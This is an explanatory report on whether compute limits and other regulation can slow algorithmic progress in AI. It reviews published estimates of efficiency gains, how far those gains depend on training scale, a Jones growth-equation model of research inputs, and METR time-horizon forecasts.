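# Whether regulation can slow algorithmic progress in AI, and how far that progress depends on capital and talent

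## What algorithmic progress is and what it would mean to slow it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods for building AI systems, as distinct from growth in the computing power behind them. A better method lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing power, or makes a new capability possible. Examples from language models include the transformer, a 2017 network design that most later language models are based on, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network to process each piece of text. Other examples are better ways to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and techniques applied after the main training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

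The speed of this progress matters to policy because many proposals to restrain AI would limit computing power, by restricting chips, data centres or the size of training runs. As methods improve, a developer can build a more capable system each year without exceeding such a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how countries might check each other's compliance, lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. But a limit on computing power might also slow the improvement of methods, since researchers need computers to test their ideas, though how much it would do so is disputed.

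### Efficiency, effective compute and the uses of computing power

Training compute is the number of computing operations in a model's final training run, which produces the version a company releases. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests one simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, at predicting text. It estimates that this requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency rose 700-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

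A model's effective compute is its physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 units of training compute to reach a certain test score this year, and next year's methods reach the same score with 500, so efficiency has doubled. If the developer also buys more chips and spends 3,000 units on next year's model, the model's effective compute is 6,000 units, which is what this year's methods would need to train an equally good model. If a regulator instead limited the developer to 1,000 units, effective compute would still double, to 2,000, unless the rule also slowed the improvement in methods.

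The example assumes that the new methods halve the compute needed at every size of training run. Some innovations are instead scale-dependent, meaning that they give a larger gain the more training compute a developer uses. The same discovery can therefore look minor on a small run and very large on a big one.

Final training runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, puts their share of research spending on compute at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The remainder goes to experimental compute, which includes trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Research compute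 is a wider term that also covers final training runs and the AI systems that help a company's own researchers. The study measured dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the operations performed.

Research compute excludes the computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a rare view of this split when it filed to go public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27% of that went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A legal limit on the size of a single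 training run would therefore leave most of a developer's research spending unaffected, while a limit on research compute would also cover experiments.

### Firm, country and world

Whether algorithmic progress is exogenous or endogenous depends on which system is being considered. It is exogenous when causes outside the system set its pace, so changing the system's capital or talent does not change the pace. It is endogenous when the system's own inputs produce it, so changing those inputs changes the pace.

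Suppose 100 equal laboratories share every discovery, and each contributes 1% of the year's improvements. If one closes its research department, it can still use the other 99%, so its managers could reasonably conclude that progress happens regardless of what they spend. But if all 100 close their research departments, the improvements stop, because progress depends entirely on their combined efforts even though no single laboratory controls it.

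Firms do not share everything, but their methods leak. Denain and Wu list several routes: publications and rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, working out from a model's behaviour how it was built, or learning that something is possible. Any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. No single company dominates the inputs either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that binds only one firm may therefore do little to slow the field, even if it greatly harms that firm.

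Countries fall in between. The economist Charles Jones modeled US growth as driven by ideas from researchers worldwide, and attributed half of the growth between 1950 and 1993 to the rise in worldwide research intensity. On that account, even a very large economy gets much of its technical progress from a shared stock of ideas to which it is one contributor. How much a national rule matters then depends on the country's share of the contributions, which in AI varies greatly between countries, and on whether the work can move abroad.

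The world as a whole cannot copy improvements from elsewhere. Some may still be exogenous in the strict sense, such as a mathematical result from another field that happens to make training cheaper, but someone has to pay for the rest.

### Two positions on whether regulation can reach it

According to the exogenous view, algorithms are ideas that arrive more or less on their own schedule and that no authority can control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the argument that they can't be controlled. Once someone has downloaded a research paper, they can copy it and pass it on at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Governing researchers is no easier, because talent is hard to measure, and privacy and the freedoms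 of association and thought rightly limit what a state may do to them. Restrictions on information might also handicap people who obey the law while leaving foreign or criminal actors unaffected.

A separate argument is that algorithmic progress follows a schedule that does not depend on computing power. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a model of this kind, though it leans the other way. In the model, researchers draw improvements from a pool that does not change as computing power grows, and they find them "in a way indifferent to compute build-out". More computers might allow more experiments, but larger experiments would not make the right method any easier to find. If this is right, a compute cap (a legal limit on the computing power for a training run, or for a company's research) weakens every year.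 Forethought cites a draft international agreement that assumes a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what originally required 27 times as much compute.

The endogenous view starts from the cost of finding new methods. Companies pay for researchers and for the computers they need to test ideas, many of which fail. The money comes from investors and customers, who pay for better models, so slower progress could reduce the funds for research. Progress may also depend directly on scale. Forethought describes a second model, in which new sets of improvements become available only as training runs grow large enough for them to matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some support for this, with evidence that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain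 most of the progress that earlier studies measured.

On this view, a regulator can restrict the resources needed to find new ideas without restricting the ideas themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* casts doubt on whether anyone can control algorithms, but its account of chips supports this view. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. Only one user can occupy a chip at a time, and its owner can cut that user off. The paper also describes a narrow supply chain, in which TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

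Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating copying and discovery as the same thing. An idea that is free to copy can still be very expensive to discover. The economics of growth has long combined these two facts. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, but the long-run rate of growth depends on how fast research effort grows. So a person can accept everything in the RSA example and still expect discovery to slow when its funding does. The remaining dispute is about how much less researchers would discover with fewer inputs, and how much of that loss would be offset by people the rule doesn't cover.

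Both positions can draw support from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Export controls limited its developer's access to the best chips, and its final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Supporters of the exogenous view can point out that the scarcity of chips did not prevent DeepSeek's improvements and may have encouraged them. Opponents can reply that the most valuable of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, and that the figure for the final run excludes any chip time used for earlier experiments.

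### Four outcomes

People who say that a rule will or won't "slow" algorithmic progress may mean any of four outcomes: a lower growth rate, a one-off delay, a stall or a decline. The table shows the first two and assumes, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency would double every year without any restriction.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
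|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Growth rate halved throughout | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| One-off delay of a year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Growth rate halved for three years | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 |

A one-off delay makes the field reach every later milestone exactly a year late. With a lower growth rate, the field keeps falling further behind, and by year 6 it is where it would otherwise have been in year 3. Both series have the same value in year 2, so someone who looked only at that year could not tell a permanent slowdown from a single lost year. In the last row, growth returns to its old rate after year 3, and the field stays a year and a half behind permanently, provided that it neither catches up nor suffers lasting damage.

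In a stall, efficiency stops rising, but AI could still advance because chips may keep improving. Conversely, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that regulation or war might pause a technology without pausing progress in its inputs. The unused potential that results is called an overhang. Developers can draw on it quickly once the pause ends, so the eventual delay would be shorter than the pause.

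A decline in algorithmic efficiency would mean that developers needed more training compute than before to reach the same capability. That could happen if teams broke up and took unwritten know-how with them, or if training runs shrank so far that scale-dependent methods lost much of their advantage. If only the growth rate falls, efficiency still rises, but more slowly than it would have at the earlier rate. This includes what Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out", in which the growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

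### A rule to assess

Suppose a rule halved the growth rate of research compute for three years, so that research compute took twice as long to double. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records OpenAI's total computing capacity, measured in electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity therefore roughly tripled each year, and the amount of computation it could support grew even faster because newer chips do more work per watt. These totals include the computers that serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to research compute. If research compute would otherwise triple every year, the rule would reduce its growth over three years from 27-fold to about 5.2-fold.

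These figures describe computing power, and an assessor has to work out what they imply for methods. The assessor first needs to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising without the rule, and how much of that rise comes from larger training runs. The next step is to estimate the elasticity of progress with respect to compute and to researchers, meaning the percentage change in progress that follows a one percent change in one of them while the other stays fixed. The assessor then has to find out whether slower progress would reduce revenue and investment, and so cut the inputs a second time. The effect also depends on whether the rule's wording covers experiments or only final runs, and on how much work would move to other methods, firms or countries. The assessor can check the estimate against past restrictions on chips and other technologies, and has to adjust it for AI systems that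 carry out research, because they turn computing power into research labour. The assessor can then judge which of the four outcomes to expect, and how large it would be.

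## Measure the progress and find how much of it depends on scale

Published estimates of the yearly increase in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things. After the three years of the example rule, a capability that takes 1,000 units of training compute today would take 37 units if efficiency tripled each year, 1 unit if it rose tenfold, and less than a hundredth of a unit if it rose sixtyfold.

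### How researchers estimate the rate

Any estimate needs the release date, training compute and capability, usually measured by test scores, of each model in a set. The simplest method is to choose a level of capability and track how the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. But only a few models are near any given level, so one unusual pair can distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that, taken at face value, this would mean efficiency rises by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

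The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why another target could have given a very different number. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to add little. For a hard target, old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and nearly all of the improvement counts as algorithmic.

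The alternative is to fit one statistical model to all the data. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues starts from a known formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a later model behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The growth rates that best fit the data imply that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by roughly a factor of three each year.

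This approach assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that the resulting bias could be large. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

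### What each estimate covers

The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models.

A later estimate uses a much wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then used the following relation:

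capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family are built with the same methods but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the central estimate of progress is sixfold a year.

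That result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra compute seems to have helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the improvement counts as better methods. The full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to ninefold if one tracks the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable models.

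The tenfold figure is a best guess by Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, in Epoch AI's newsletter. It covers all training, including post-training, and counts better data along with better algorithms. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could account for such a rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold annual progress would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between two models whose designs are not that different. He attributes most of the gain to better data, such as carefully filtered text and synthetic examples, though he isn't sure the numbers add up.

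The highest estimate concerns catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025. It finds that the compute required falls 16-fold a year using the median across capability levels, and almost 60-fold using a weighted average. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because later developers can train smaller models on the first model's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

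Readers disputed the result in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One critic objected that it depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stood, namely that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models use more computing power each time they answer, which training compute does not capture. Still, the two sides' forecasts were not far apart. The author predicted a 20-fold fall over the following year for one level of capability, and the critic's forecast implied about 13-fold.

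| Source | What it covers | Annual gain in efficiency | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64×, after an update of the data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

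*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but they do not necessarily confirm each other. One comes from pretraining data, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one comes from the prices developers charge for using their models. The most recent rates are the least reliable because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the training compute of models released since 2024 is uncertain.

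For the example rule, threefold is a reasonable low case and tenfold a reasonable central one. The catch-up rate instead indicates how soon a developer with little compute could reproduce what a leading developer has already built.

### Breaking the total into its parts

None of these totals shows which inventions produced the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to reconstruct the total from the contributions of individual inventions. It takes that total, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

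They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a model and measures the loss in efficiency. The test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way to represent word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. The gain was a factor of 1.67 from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and 1.87 from a better position for the step that keeps the network's internal numbers stable. Changing the schedule of adjustments made less than 5% difference.

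Multiplying such gains together overstates their joint effect. With the change from the previous type of network included, the individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. The researchers compare this to testing a modern car's engine by replacing it with one from a Model T. The old engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test exaggerates what the modern engine contributes by itself.

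Some advances were too difficult to test at this size, so the researchers took figures from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The figure of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

The researchers then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained modern transformers, transformers with four components reverted to early versions, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the design that transformers replaced. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, separately for each kind of model.

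The fitted curves treat a loss of 1.9 as the minimum any model can reach. The remaining loss fell in proportion to training compute to the power −0.093 for modern transformers, −0.089 for early-style transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To halve it, a modern transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. The modern transformer's lead in compute efficiency over the LSTM therefore widens as models grow, from 7.9-fold at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. The two kinds of transformer had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the refinements made since 2017 help by about the same factor at every size.

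The benefit of changing how developers divide their compute also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in the Chinchilla paper, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The MIT researchers calculated how much more compute developers need if they follow the older advice. This factor shrinks at first as compute rises and then grows, reaching 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The calculation assumes that developers did follow the older advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

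At a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the reconstruction multiplies three factors: 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers that followed Kaplan's advice, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rebalancing and 2.6 for the scale-independent improvements. Their product, before rounding, is 3,360, or about 2.1-fold a year. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and might come from data, smaller inventions or errors in the fitted exponents.

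Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which can be expressed as doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings. The transformer accounts for 8.5 of these and the rebalancing for 1.9, or 10.3 together after rounding, which is 88% of the total. The scale-independent improvements account for the other 1.4. The 88% is a share of the doublings and can be misread as a share of the gain itself. The scale-independent improvements alone would have produced a 2.6-fold gain, less than a thousandth of 3,360. With only the two scale-dependent changes, the gain would have been about 1,300-fold.

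### Why the rate depends on scale and on the baseline

Someone who trained only small models over this period would have seen much slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total gain at 10¹⁶ operations at perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law implies a larger gain from hardware, about 32-fold over a decade. Frontier developers saw thousands-fold gains from the same inventions because their training runs were far larger. Cunningham and colleagues put the gains at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, slightly above the 2.1-fold in the latest version of the MIT study.

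Efficiency can therefore appear to rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer each year with 4.1 times as much compute, which is about how fast the compute behind notable models has grown. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the annual gain by that measure is zero. Both rates are correct, and they differ only because they use different reference algorithms.

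Suppose that training runs grow in line with research compute, so that over three years they grow 27-fold without the example rule and 5.2-fold with it. At the ratio above, efficiency measured against LSTMs would rise about 3.1-fold without the rule and 1.8-fold with it. Measured against ordinary transformers, efficiency would not rise in either case, and the rule's only visible effect would be smaller training runs. Both comparisons describe the same models, so an assessor who takes the slower progress from the LSTM comparison and then adds the full loss from smaller transformer runs counts part of the harm twice. It is safer to use today's methods as the baseline and ask how the rule would affect future inventions.

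### From small models to the frontier

The MIT team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Its conclusion is about training runs more than 100,000 times larger than its largest LSTM run, judging by Epoch AI's description of the experiments, in which Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation. In the MIT team's own checks, which hold the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total of 3,360 falls to 485 if the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. An earlier version of the study gave a figure of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations. The larger amount of computation explains only about a factor of two of the gap between that figure and 3,360, so revisions to the study account for the rest.

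Some of the checks are reassuring. The exponent for modern transformers agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found using the same method of splitting text. At the training scale of 2017, the extrapolation gives transformers a 77-fold advantage, compared with the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical data. Changing the assumed unavoidable loss makes little difference. Droppo and Elibol also found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modeling speech.

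The LSTM results are harder to trust. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, a simple optimiser long seemed much worse for transformers until researchers found settings that removed most of its disadvantage. Several earlier studies also found that the choice of architecture or optimiser barely changed the exponents.

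Scale explains recent progress less well. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little, and suggests that better data is the more likely cause. The MIT experiments did not vary the data and cover innovations only up to 2023, so they leave out reasoning models, which one estimate equates to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The evidence that transformers gained from scale is fairly strong, and the two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the total in all the sensitivity tests. The evidence for the exact total is much weaker, and it would be unwise to assume that 88% of future progress will also depend on scale.

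### Which innovations depend on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attempts to classify innovations one by one. It calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at low and high compute. It calls scale-dependent innovations compute-dependent, and these may help little or even do harm at low compute. Using published results, it estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier words. It classifies all three as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent methods were smaller, at about 1.7 times each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation.

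They then tested some of the methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, whereas fully training the larger model would take about 600,000. The researchers compared how many steps a model needed to reach the same loss with and without each method. A ratio below 1 means that the new method wasted compute.

| Method | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
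|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (better use of chip memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in use) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as the classification predicts, but neither outperformed the ordinary model. The compute-independent methods helped at both sizes, but their combined gain almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would add little at the frontier. The two sizes are too close together to show whether it would, or whether the compute-dependent methods would eventually deliver large gains.

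The classification is also open to dispute. Sanderson and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as strongly compute-dependent, while the MIT team counts them as a scale-independent gain of at most 2x. The higher figures rest partly on a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Multi-query attention is on the compute-dependent list even though it mainly makes finished models cheaper to run and saves almost nothing in training. Both groups agree on how to classify the transformer, the largest item in either account.

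Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow improvement in language models but could not stop it, since developers could still adopt compute-independent methods. Their results support this for existing methods, but don't show how many new ones researchers would find with fewer computers for experiments.

### Discovery, validation and payoff

An innovation can need compute for discovery, validation or payoff. Discovery means finding the idea and seeing that it works. Validation means showing that it still works at the scale a developer intends to use. Payoff is the saving or improvement in the final training run, and a scale-dependent method needs a large run to deliver it. An innovation can need little compute for one of these and a lot for another. For example, a researcher might think of a new design on a laptop, and a company might then need thousands of chips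 to find out whether it is worth adopting.

Kaplan's advice shows the need for validation. Later researchers traced its errors partly to the small models behind it. The advice did little harm at that size, but at the scale of 2023 it would have wasted almost three-quarters of a developer's training compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A small test can also lead developers to reject a useful method. Someone who had tried sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have seen it double the cost of training.

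The annual rates in the first table measure payoff, since they come from finished models and leave out the failed experiments behind them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures payoff too, but it suggests that limits on compute would also obstruct discovery, because a transformative method may look unremarkable in a small test. The paper's own experiments provide some evidence against this, since eight old chips were enough to detect that transformers improve faster with scale. But the team knew in advance which designs to compare, unlike a researcher with hundreds of untested ideas.

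Sanderson and colleagues say that their labels refer to validation and payoff, and that researchers may often first find compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Barnett's 2025 catalogue of the compute used to develop individual innovations is more direct evidence about discovery.

The example rule covers all research compute, so it could affect any of the three, and developers would have some choice about where to cut. Final runs take only a small share of research spending, so a company could keep them large by cutting experiments. That would protect the gains from known methods but leave less compute for finding and validating new ones. The damage might then take a year or more to appear in released models, and its size would depend on how much experimental compute affects the rate of new ideas.

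## Estimate how progress responds to computing power and researchers

A laboratory could measure most directly how far new methods depend on computing power and researchers by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they discover. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes randomising compute budgets, though Cunningham and colleagues expect such trials to be expensive. Economists have so far relied on an equation from growth theory and about ten years of patchy company records.

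### The Jones equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist who traced much of US growth to rising research effort, proposed an equation for how researchers produce ideas. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. R is the quantity of research inputs, such as researchers and experimental compute, and θ is a constant for their general productivity.

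The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the improvement. A lower value means some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because two teams test the same idea. At 0.5, doubling the inputs produces only 41% more improvement.

The exponent β allows for diminishing returns, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

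growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, each rise in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder. Suppose β is 1, efficiency starts at 1, and a research team of fixed size adds 1 to it every year. Growth is 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. If β were zero, the same team could sustain a constant percentage growth rate. The evidence favours a β above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent on A is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1.

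For the growth rate to stay constant, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Steady progress therefore requires:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

or, rearranged:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it equals 1 and research inputs triple every year, efficiency also triples every year. If the inputs stop growing, researchers still find improvements, but the percentage growth rate declines towards zero. If the inputs grow half as fast, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves. A regulator could therefore slow progress by making research grow more slowly, without reducing research below its present level.

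The return to research is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of inputs, so using this result doesn't require separate values for λ and β. Cunningham and colleagues take both growth rates to be about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth of about 3.7-fold a year for compute, 2.3-fold for staff and 3-fold for algorithms. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, these figures imply a return of about 0.95. Both calculations assume that the inputs caused the improvements, but the division would give the same number if algorithms had improved on their own while companies happened to be expanding.

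### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the Jones equation to forecast AI capability if compute grew more slowly. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

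The model assumes that time horizon depends only on effective compute. It also assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Together with the Jones equation, these assumptions give:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. The researchers estimate it at 0.454, so doubling effective compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 37%. They also assume that training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total. Both then grow at the same rate, and halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

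This result follows from the assumptions, so it isn't evidence for them. Whitfill and colleagues treated compute as the limiting input because they found that plausible and because it simplifies the mathematics. But the steady exponential trends they start from would look the same if algorithms improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute, so past data on those trends can't show which is true. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. If the efficiency gains are unrelated to compute, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by a quarter instead of a half.

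In an appendix, the researchers add human labour as a second input. They estimate that if compute growth halves but OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45%. Their calculation uses a weight of 0.67 for labour, but the Ho and Whitfill essay they cite for that figure uses it for compute. Swapping the weights changes the estimate only slightly, to about 46%. More than half of the fall comes directly from smaller training runs, and the rest comes from slower discovery of new methods.

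They also ran a limited test on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used essentially the same methods and varied the amount of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other test scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

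One common slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and tests. The line flattened among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The fit supports the assumption that more compute lengthens the time horizon in a regular way when methods stay the same. Because the test held methods constant, it cannot measure how compute affects the discovery of better ones.

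### What the forecast predicts, and the 2026 measurements

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into a forecast using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards and chips would keep improving as they had since 2018.

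Under these assumptions, an AI agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because developers have more progress left to make when the slowdown starts. It also grows if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, which the flattening among the largest models might indicate. A version of the forecast that allows for this raises the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

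Measurements from 2026 are already well above the forecast's near-term path, which roughly continues the seven-month doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Doubling in seven months would have brought that to about 7 hours by March 2026. That month, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

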